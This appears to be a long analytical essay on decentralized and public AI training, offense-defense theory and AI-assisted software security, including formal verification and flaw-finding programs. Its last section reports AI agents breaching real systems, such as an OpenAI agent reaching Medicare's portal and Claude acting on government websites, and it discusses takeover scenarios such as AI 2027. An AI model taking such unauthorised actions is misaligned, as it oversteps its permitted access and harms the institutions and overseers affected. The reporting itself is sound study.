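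The main technical obstacle to shared training is bandwidth. In the simplest method, every participant keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, they exchange their corrections to all the parameters so that the copies stay the same. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take around 5,000 years.

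Participants can send less data by sharing corrections less often and sending less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then divided its corrections into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. A full block would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. The shortened version needed 2 bits for each number's rough size and 12 for its position. That made 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or 146 times less. With sharing only once every 30 steps, each participant sent about 4,400 times less data overall. Participants saved what they left out and added it to later corrections, so little was permanently lost.

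Anyone with suitable equipment could join without permission, so participants did not know one another and could not assume that others' work was sound. A validator, a program that scores submissions, tested samples of them to see whether they reduced the model's errors. It penalized participants whose work helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, a sign that they had copied someone else's work. The system also rescaled unusually large corrections so that no participant could dominate the result. A bad contribution usually does little more harm than wasting some of the group's work.

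The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B. That was a good result for strangers working over the internet, but Meta had released Llama 2 in 2023. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which excludes nearly all individuals. The project had no central owner, but all participants relied on one company, Cloudflare, for the storage service through which they exchanged their work.

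*Agora* (2026) describes a training run that ordinary people could join more easily. In 40 days, 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Each computer held only one section of the model and passed its results to the next computer. The network achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional data center. No participant ever held the complete weights, so none could run the model alone.

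Alexander has put the largest shared training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and technical estimates broadly support him. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. That is about 0.1 percent of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, and about 0.7 percent of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, so the share could reasonably be anywhere from a tenth of a percent to nearly one percent.

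Epoch AI found that the largest shared training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, shared training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because the networks would have to attract enormous amounts of equipment. Folding@home, the largest project of its kind, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not the leading models of 2025. Adding participants also makes training less efficient. By a rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 might need six times as much computing as a single data center for the same result.

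The owners of large data centers therefore keep a large lead. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, it could repeat all the computing used to train Covenant-72B in less than an hour.

Progress in shared training would also weaken some safeguards that other plans depend on. Plan A relies on governments finding nearly all AI chips in large data centers, and Buterin's emergency pause would leave consumer devices running. Epoch AI notes that shared training limits how far governments can regulate models by watching large data centers. If shared training ever approached the frontier, people who wanted both wide access and a working pause might have to choose between them.

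### Public AI

Governments can pay for much more computing than volunteers can. Public AI means publicly funded models and computers that people can use on public terms. It gives users an alternative if a company raises its prices or withdraws a product, and it lets independent researchers study how a capable model works.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing center to build Apertus, a family of models released in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss group released the training data and code along with the weights. By contrast, none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A company that downloads one of these 16 models can change it but cannot fully check what went into it or rebuild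 it.

Larger public projects are becoming possible. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on the European Union's shared computers, something engineers had considered unfeasible.

Private donors can also support open projects. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that anyone could watch live. The Marin team also published a prediction of the finished model's score on a standard test, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing through their foundation. The gift is generous, but it makes an open project dependent on the family of the man who runs the leading chip company. A donor can decline to pay for the next model, though nobody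 can take back a model already released.

The table compares these projects with commercial models. The figures for the last three rows are Epoch AI's estimates, and the others use the rule of six operations per parameter and token. (For Marin, the calculation counts only the 23 billion parameters in use at any moment.)

| Model | Source of computing | Operations (× 10²²) | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
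| Agora's 8.6B model | Volunteers' machines | 2.6 | 0.04% |
| Covenant-72B | Independent participants | 48 | 0.7% |
| Marin 535B | Private gift | 250 | 4% |
| Apertus 70B | Public supercomputer | 630 | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Company | 580 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Company | 6,600 | 100% |
| Grok 4 | Company | 50,000 | 760% |

Apertus used about as much computing power as Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026, but was never near the frontier. Public computers are therefore not enough without skilled staff, good data and the later training that makes a model useful. Public AI also strengthens governments, which may want to favor their own agencies or deny critics access. Publishing the weights partly guards against this, because a government cannot then cut off people who already have a copy and somewhere to run it.

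### Plurality

Wider access does not settle how people who disagree should govern a technology they all use. The book *Plurality* (2024) proposes technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote it with a community of contributors. Buterin includes the book's approach among his remedies because it lets many groups act together without merging into one large organization.

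Taiwan used a website called Polis in 2015, when Uber's arrival set off a dispute with taxi drivers. Participants could post short statements and vote on other people's, but they could not reply to one another, which discouraged quarrels. Software grouped participants by how they voted and highlighted statements that won support in every group. People on both sides cared about issues such as insurance and fair rules for drivers, and the government drew on these points when it wrote new regulations.

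Suppose 900 taxi drivers and 100 Uber passengers vote on two proposals. All the drivers and none of the passengers support banning Uber, while 80 percent of each group supports requiring insurance. In a simple count, the ban wins by 90 percent to 80. If the software instead multiplies the two groups' levels of support, insurance wins by 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) to 0 (1 × 0). As with Community Notes, the larger group cannot win by numbers alone.

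Participants in such a process check one another, but they depend on someone with power to act on the result. Taiwan's officials chose to listen, and if they had not, the participants could have publicized the agreement and voted against the government later. A company powerful enough to ignore the government could also ignore the website. AI agents could flood the vote with fake participants, so the method increasingly needs the kind of private proof of identity that Buterin's community tested with Zupass.

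### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine try to explain why powerful people might stop listening to ordinary people by comparing advanced AI to oil. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs educated, productive citizens less, and in many such countries the rulers have grown rich while most people stayed poor. Drago and Laine think AI could have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace employees higher up.

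Suppose a government spends $10,000 to train a worker, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. If it taxes earnings at 30 percent, it gets back $15,000, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the training. If AI takes over most of that work and her earnings rise by only $20,000, the government gets back $6,000 and loses $4,000. It then has no financial reason to train her, though it may still do so out of kindness or because voters insist.

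Norway avoided the curse. It already had a strong democracy and a capable civil service when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen democratic institutions before AI replaces most human work. They also want to spread AI that makes individuals more productive, so that people remain worth employing and can start their own businesses.

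They face the same objection as the open letter's signers, that spreading AI also arms attackers. Like Buterin, they would develop defensive technology, partly because fear of a disaster is one of the best arguments for giving a few people control of AI.

Drago and Laine founded the company Workshop Labs to put part of this into practice by building personal models that learn from an individual's work. An accountant's model, for example, could learn how she handles unusual cases, which no general model would know. But her employer would also find that model valuable, perhaps more valuable than the accountant herself. The model would protect her only if she controlled who used it, and she would have much less control if it ran on her employer's computers.

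## What the visions assume about attack and defense

Drago and Laine, Buterin, and the signers of the open letter all want capable AI to be much more widely available, and they expect defenders to keep up with the attackers who would also get it. Political scientists were asking when defenders can keep up long before the question came up about AI.

### Jervis's two questions

A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. This security dilemma can lead to arms races and wars even among states that only want to keep what they have. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

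| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous, because striking first is often the best protection | Rivals are wary, but each can protect itself without endangering the others much |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression can succeed, but peaceful states can show their intentions and get some warning | Safest, because peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack |

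Jervis used "advantage" in two senses. The first is whether a dollar spent on defense offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether striking first is better than waiting, which affects how dangerous a crisis is. For example, if two AI companies could each destroy the other's data centers in a surprise attack, then even if both wanted peace, each would fear that the other would strike first.

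Beliefs about the balance between attack and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and thought attack had the advantage, so they hurried to mobilize. In fact, machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. Jervis thought the European powers would have been in the safest of his four worlds if they had understood their own weapons.

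D/acc tries to move the world toward that safest cell. Air filters belong there because they can't be used as weapons, but a program that finds software flaws doesn't, because both attackers and defenders can use it.

Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance is a usable idea, because it has no agreed definition and, they say, nobody can measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes a dispute over whether states can judge one another's intentions from the weapons they choose. Some theorists think they can, and others reply that an aggressor would take care to look peaceful.

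A shift toward defense may also do harm before it does good. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense is much easier than attack. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. The states do worst between these extremes, where they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. If this is right, a half-finished d/acc program could leave rival states worse off than no program. The result is less relevant to engineered diseases, since an attack that is easy to launch can still kill millions.

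### When both sides spend more

Many definitions of the balance between attack and defense treat it as a fixed ratio. On this view, an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million would need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. AI could also change the ratio, because it works like extra spending by letting each side do much more of what it already does.

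Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, with room for one division at each, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at every crossing. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses a fifth of it, and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two or three divisions on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, only 0.8 do, and with five the attacker can't break through anywhere.

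When both sides add troops, the attacker benefits at first because it can concentrate them on weak points. Eventually the defender has enough to cover the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France did not extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defense might have done notably better.

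The same pattern appears in their model of software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that it found and the defender missed. On a machine that never installs the fixes, the attacker can use all 100*p* flaws it found. The last column shows the result if a fifth of machines never install the fixes.

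| Share each side finds | Usable flaws on updated machines | Usable flaws on machines never updated | Average over all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 21 |

Better AI for finding flaws therefore helps attackers until each side finds half of them. After that it helps defenders, but only on machines whose owners install the fixes. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the fifth of machines that don't get the fixes account for about 96 percent of the remaining danger. Those machines are in more danger than the table suggests, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. An attacker who studied every fix could use any flaw that either side had found, or 75 of them when *p* is 50 percent.

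### What the flaw model leaves out

Counting flaws makes the defender's position look better than it is, because an attacker needs only one flaw it can use. When both sides have found 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has, on average, about one usable flaw, and a 63 percent chance of having at least one. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, both sides would have to find 99.99 percent of the flaws.

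The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, and AI lets people write far more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared, so the speed of writing code matters as well as the speed of checking it.

Another simplification, treating the two searches as unrelated, favors the attacker in the model. Two people who use the same AI will probably find many of the same flaws. If their discoveries were identical, the attacker would have none left to exploit. Similarity helps the defender here, although shared blind spots are dangerous among AIs that check one another. An attacker could avoid this overlap by training an unusual AI of its own, which is easier with open weights.

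Not every kind of conflict follows this pattern. It appears when a defender who fully covers a point is safe there and can cover every point by spending enough. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor hits its target 80 percent of the time, and the defender fires two at every missile. Four percent of missiles get through, an average of 0.4 in an attack with 10 missiles and 40 in an attack with 1,000, so growth on both sides favors the attacker. The defender can't solve this by adding ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. A swarm of small drones might be able to cover every point, since drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

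They leave attacks with pathogens to later work. That is a large gap for d/acc, since Buterin's hopes for biological defense depend on clean air in nearly every building where people gather.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some attacks may have no workable defense at any level of spending. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

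In his main example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Real ones need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If ordinary people could have made a bomb at home from common materials, some would have.

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) proposes that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop their citizens from planning a crime in secret, no authority can make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy the world. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

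A rough calculation shows why Bostrom turns to surveillance. If one person in ten million would use an easily made bomb, then 800 of the world's eight billion people would. A police force that stopped 99 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom concludes that stabilizing such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He recognizes that a tyrant could abuse these powers, and offers the hypothesis as one more consideration in judging them.

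Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns that relying too heavily on governance could do harm.

Buterin's alternative to such surveillance is to "armor the sheep", which means protecting the potential targets. Where no single power dominates, rivals would see one state's attempt to watch everyone as a threat, which is another case of the security dilemma. Protecting targets is a good answer to Bostrom for diseases and hacking but a poor one for easily made nuclear bombs, because no city can be protected against a nuclear explosion.

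Buterin gave his other answer in reply to Wei Dai, a cryptographer and computer scientist, who argued that AI would speed up research in every direction at once and that one line of research that favored attackers might be enough to cause extinction. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that strong defense in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Cannon defeated castles, for example, but he doubts that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

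Buterin's reply is persuasive for attacks that must pass through a well-defended domain, and Dai's objection is persuasive for attacks that can go around it. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a laboratory's computers and, once inside, an 80 percent chance of making and spreading a deadly virus. If it has to do both, its chance is 8 percent, and strong computer security makes up for weak biological defense. Now suppose it could do enough damage either by hacking or by releasing a virus it already has. If it tries both, with the same odds for each, it has an 82 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

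### Changing the order of inventions

If some inventions are dangerous only until others arrive, people can reduce the danger by changing the order in which they arrive. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed this idea in a 2022 paper, where they recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Buterin credits this principle, called differential technology development, to effective altruists.

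Helpful technologies can be divided into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. An air filter is a defensive technology. A DNA synthesizer that refuses to make dangerous sequences is a safety technology, because the refusal makes a risky tool less risky. Solar power is a substitute for coal. D/acc concentrates on defensive technology, though Buterin's preference for AI tools over independent agents is closer to substitution.

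Suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in three years and a good defense in six, leaving the world exposed for three years. Bringing the defense forward by a year and delaying the tool by a year would cut the exposure to one year. In this example, delay helps as much as acceleration, which is a reason not to treat the two as rival philosophies. Sandbrink and his co-authors admit that the principle requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. They think both are sometimes possible, and that acting after a harmful technology has begun to spread can still help.

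Societal adaptation starts from the assumption that an AI capability will spread. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues set out the idea in 2024 and defined it as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They describe ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. If AI can copy voices, for example, banks can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, telephone companies can screen suspicious calls, and insurers can repay people who lose their savings. Only the screening looks much like a new technology, so a d/acc program that funded inventors and ignored banks' rules could miss cheap protection.

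The gap between closed and open models matters because defenders need time to adapt. A bank might change its rules in three months, but a hospital that has to replace old equipment may need years, so a gap of three or eight months would be too short for it.

### Five assumptions

People can rely on defense in a future with many AIs only if they can recognize defensive technologies in advance and defenders get AI comparable to the attackers' in time. The defenses must also reach everyone who needs them and be hard to use for attack, and the world must be able to survive an attack that gets through. Critics dispute each of these assumptions.

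#### Sorting technologies in advance

Nielsen's objection that people can call almost anything defensive is old. When diplomats tried to ban offensive weapons between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga replied that a weapon's type depends on "which end of it you are looking at." Tanks led the German invasion of France in 1940, but French tanks could have stopped it if they had been used better. In the present war, Ukraine has protected its coast by sinking Russian ships. Buterin notes that Ukraine has had its greatest success at sea, where it cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own.

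The best reply came from the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, who said that although nobody could draw a fine line, practical people knew that some things lay well to one side of it. Jervis suggested asking whether a weapon can keep others out without also being able to invade them. Air filters and verified software pass this test easily, while AI that finds software flaws or designs proteins does not.

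Developers also have a reason to misjudge their own work. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change about 10 percent of what they do and describe the other 90 percent in his terms. A funder could reduce this problem by having outsiders classify projects, perhaps including someone paid to work out how to misuse them.

#### Comparable AI in time

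Kokotajlo's main objection to Buterin is that friendly AI will arrive too late, and the flaw model shows how much timing matters. If the attacker finds a share *a* of the 100 flaws and the defender finds a share *d*, the attacker can use 100*a*(1 − *d*) of them. An attacker with a better AI might find 90 percent when the defender finds 50 percent, which leaves 45 usable flaws. If the shares are reversed, 5 are left, and if both sides find 90 percent, 9 are left. For the defender, equal access is therefore much better than being behind, but not as good as getting access first.

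Defenders can often act first. A software company can search its own code before anyone outside sees it, and an AI developer can give hospitals and power companies its newest model before releasing it more widely. Britain's AI Security Institute makes this argument for a longer gap between closed and open models. The argument holds if the leading developer is on the defenders' side, but not if that developer's own AI is the attacker, as in *AI 2027*.

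#### Protection for everyone

The neglected machines in the table illustrate Papadatos's warning that hospitals adapt more slowly than ransomware gangs. Buterin is well aware of this problem. He thinks much of the technology for stopping airborne disease requires no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money, but most of this work stalled after Covid.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that a computer's owner can change almost any part of it once someone finds a weakness, but people are stuck with the bodies they evolved to have. He thought AI might therefore favor defense when machines attack other machines, but favor attack when the targets are people.

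Buterin replied that people should put machines between themselves and the threat. His example was a cryptocurrency wallet that shows the likely result of a payment and warns its user about suspicious sites. Wiblin agreed that cleaner indoor air might similarly protect people from disease. Such protections are most useful when they need no effort from the people they protect, as with an air filter. Software that updates itself also needs no effort from its users, but whoever controls the updates could use them to attack every machine at once.

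#### Defenses that cannot attack

Even pure defenses can make aggression easier. Jervis observed that criminals also wear bulletproof vests. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that once his country had fortified its western border, Central European states would see that France could not march into Germany to help them, and would rethink their policies. These immobile forts freed the German army to attack elsewhere.

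Nuclear strategists concluded that when two states deter each other by threatening to destroy each other's cities, defending one side's cities threatens the other, because the defended side could then strike without fearing retaliation. Biological defenses might have the same effect. A state that had filtered the air in its buildings and vaccinated its own people could release a virus abroad at much less risk to itself.

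This is a serious problem for defenses that one country builds alone, but a much smaller one if everyone gets them at about the same time. D/acc has a good reply because it asks for decentralized as well as defensive technology. A vaccine recipe that anyone can read protects the attacker's victims too. Balvi's rule that its projects must be open source saves money, and it also helps avoid the fear that a secret national program with the same scientists and vaccines could cause in neighboring countries.

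#### Surviving one failure

A plural future is supposed to survive attacks that partly succeed. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or something equally bad. An attack on that scale could kill more than a billion people and still be called "survivable", since most people would live. Even one such attack might also frighten people into accepting the global surveillance that d/acc is meant to avoid.

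Repeated attacks can also wear down the odds of a strong defense holding. If each serious attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past every defense, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. People might lower the odds by learning from failed attempts, as airlines have done by studying crashes. Nielsen worries about recipes for ruin because the first use might leave nobody able to learn from it.

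Buterin's best reply is that the risk of failure would deter a powerful AI. That risk would do much less to deter the few people who want destruction and don't expect to survive it. He needs the defenses to stop these people nearly every time, or the worst weapons to stay hard to make. Keeping those weapons hard to make may require restricting some knowledge or equipment, which d/acc's supporters generally dislike.

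### Bargains and markets when attack is easy

Cooperative AI does not seem to need a defensive advantage, since its agreements rely on the threat of punishment. But a victim can punish only if it survives. Return to the two companies that get 3 each per round by keeping a safety rule, while a company that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Now suppose that breaking the rule also has a chance *q* of crippling the rival, after which the cheater gets 5 forever. Keeping the rule is at least as good only if

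*δ* ≥ 1 / (2(1 − *q*)),

where *δ* is again the weight a company gives to the next round.

The required weight is 0.5 when *q* is zero, as before, 0.625 when *q* is 20 percent, and 0.8 when *q* is 37.5 percent. At 50 percent it reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Agreements between rivals can therefore survive some attacker advantage, but they break down once a surprise attack is likely to leave nobody able to respond.

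The ability to retaliate can make a country or company safer even if it cannot stop an attack. Jervis noted that neither superpower could defend its cities against nuclear missiles, yet both were fairly secure because each could retaliate from submarines after losing its cities. He considered this as good as a defensive advantage in several ways. AI companies or states could protect their ability to respond, for example by keeping copies of their models in several countries. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which is possible with missiles but may not be with a virus or a stolen AI.

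Markets of agents need even less defense for everyday purposes. Customers don't have to be able to prevent fraud, because a court can seize the bond of an agent that cheats them. But neither bonds nor bargaining would stop a catastrophe. A market could work well for years in a world where attack was easy and still offer no protection against a single participant who wanted to destroy it.

Proposals to spread access to AI depend most on defense. Parties to an agreement can exclude a known cheat, and the operators of a market can cancel an agent's credentials, but nobody can recall published weights. Advocates of wide release are relying on defenses to hold from the day of release onward, including on machines whose owners have never heard of the model.

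## Computer security as a test

Computer security is a good test of whether defenders can keep up, because both attackers and defenders already use strong AI. Many security professionals expect software always to have flaws, and think the best anyone can do is fix them quickly and keep a few undisclosed ones as a threat against enemies. Buterin disagrees. His case against *AI 2027* depends on his being right, because his defenses fail if the leading AI can hack every city at once.

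### The end state Buterin expects

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin calls the "endgame" of cybersecurity "very defense-favoring." He accepts that if only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding flaws, the attacker will find plenty to exploit. But once everyone has such tools, developers will run them on every change to their code and fix the flaws they find before release. Anyone who attacks the finished program will then be searching code that an equally good AI has already checked. For critical code, developers can also prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. Sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it doesn't expose the whole machine, reduces the amount of code that has to meet this standard.

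His evidence includes a trend line of flaws per thousand lines of code in software written with the best security techniques. This is weak support because an AI compiled the figures and most software is not written with those techniques. His argument from consistency is better. *AI 2027* imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. If these copies cannot write code without serious flaws, they are probably much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

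Buterin expects some flaws to survive even then. People's intentions are complicated, so a program can do exactly what its code specifies and still not do what anyone wanted. In parts of software that don't matter for security, companies will keep using better tools to write more code or spend less, rather than to remove every flaw. He thinks neither problem affects whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive."

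That argument underestimates how hard it is to check software against its designers' intentions. Suppose a hospital's software lets every doctor in a region change any patient's drug dose. Even if the code runs exactly as written, one stolen password could endanger thousands of patients. An AI can't recognize this as a flaw unless it knows what the hospital meant to allow. Such mistakes are also hard to find automatically because they rarely make a program crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. AI can therefore help find these mistakes too, but with less certainty than a proof would give.

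### What a proof covers

Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. Suppose a program copies a message into a space that holds 100 characters. If each character has 256 possible values, there are about 10²⁴¹ different messages of that length alone, and testers can try only a tiny fraction. A proof can cover every message, for example by showing that the program starts writing at position 0, moves forward one position at a time, and stops before position 100. The program then can't write outside the space, whatever the message's content or length.

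A small checking program, such as Lean or Rocq, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. This partly answers Demski's worry that a misaligned AI would supply poor defenses, since a sound checker would reject a false proof even from a hostile AI. The AI could still refuse to help, and people would have to state for themselves what they wanted proved.

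Until recently, proving software correct took too much work to be practical. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need more than 2,000 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned each test into a general statement that no input would make the program crash, and then proved it. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) puts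 the total at about 180 million lines of proof, and adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed.

The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 particular ways into the code, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of chip. A function that no fuzz test reaches has no proof, and a program that never crashes can still give someone's files to a stranger. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel did everything its specification required, which is much harder than showing that it doesn't crash, so comparing the two efforts exaggerates how far costs have fallen, though they have clearly fallen a long way.

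Other teams soon went further in some respects. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about an entire program running on x86, the kind of chip in most personal computers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that the code behind the messaging app Signal provides several of its promised protections, such as protecting old messages if someone later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which state what "secure" means and how the chip behaves. That is only one line in 250, but three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel.

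Those trusted lines and the software around them can still contain mistakes. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified code. Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher attacked a verified compression program with random inputs and found a flaw in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and modeling the system correctly. This is Buterin's problem of human intentions again, and AI helps least with this part of the work.

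### Finding flaws first

Most software will not have proofs for years, so defenders also need to find ordinary flaws before attackers do. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether AI could do this without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. By DARPA's count, they found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code.

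One of the finalists, FuzzingBrain, later searched 26 open-source projects and found 62 new vulnerabilities. The projects' maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. These results are more useful than the competition's because real maintainers had to accept the fixes. They also show that work stalls after flaws are reported, since more than two in five had no fix yet.

Early-access programs gave defenders stronger models. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing to large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Mozilla used the model on its Firefox browser and said that Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws the model had found. This is close to what Buterin predicts, because Mozilla was able to use the better AI before attackers had anything comparable.

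Finding flaws was again faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the program, it said that more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities its model had found were still unpatched. A large company can assign hundreds of engineers to such a backlog, but many widely used libraries have one or two unpaid maintainers. Undisclosed flaws can still be exploited until they are patched, and a list of thousands of them gives attackers a reason to steal it.

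### Machines that wait for fixes

A fix works only once people install it. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. But Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were already known to use, and that about 8 percent were still open after a year.

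If owners install fixes at a steady rate and half have done so after 55 days, 94 percent of machines are still exposed on day five. To protect 90 percent of machines by day five, half of the owners would have to install the fixes within a day and a half. These figures predate the strongest AI, and attacks have since become easier to develop. An open-weight model, for example, turned Firefox's published fixes into attacks.

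Some machines never get fixes. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the May 2017 WannaCry outbreak two months before it struck, but the outbreak still disrupted hospitals across England. The National Audit Office estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Better AI for finding flaws would not have helped those hospitals, which needed someone to update or replace their computers.

Verification will reach such places last. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small programs that many people use, planning for their adoption from the beginning, and using quicker, less ambitious protections for larger systems. Banks and governments still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, and the people who understood some of these programs have retired. An AI might translate them into a safer language, but somebody would have to know what the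 programs were supposed to do.

Buterin's claim about the end state therefore applies to new code. Most people depend on old code, and the claim could be true of new code decades before it is true of the code they use.

### AI agents that broke in

In 2026, AI agents breached real systems although no one had told them to. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real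 websites, including some US government sites. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

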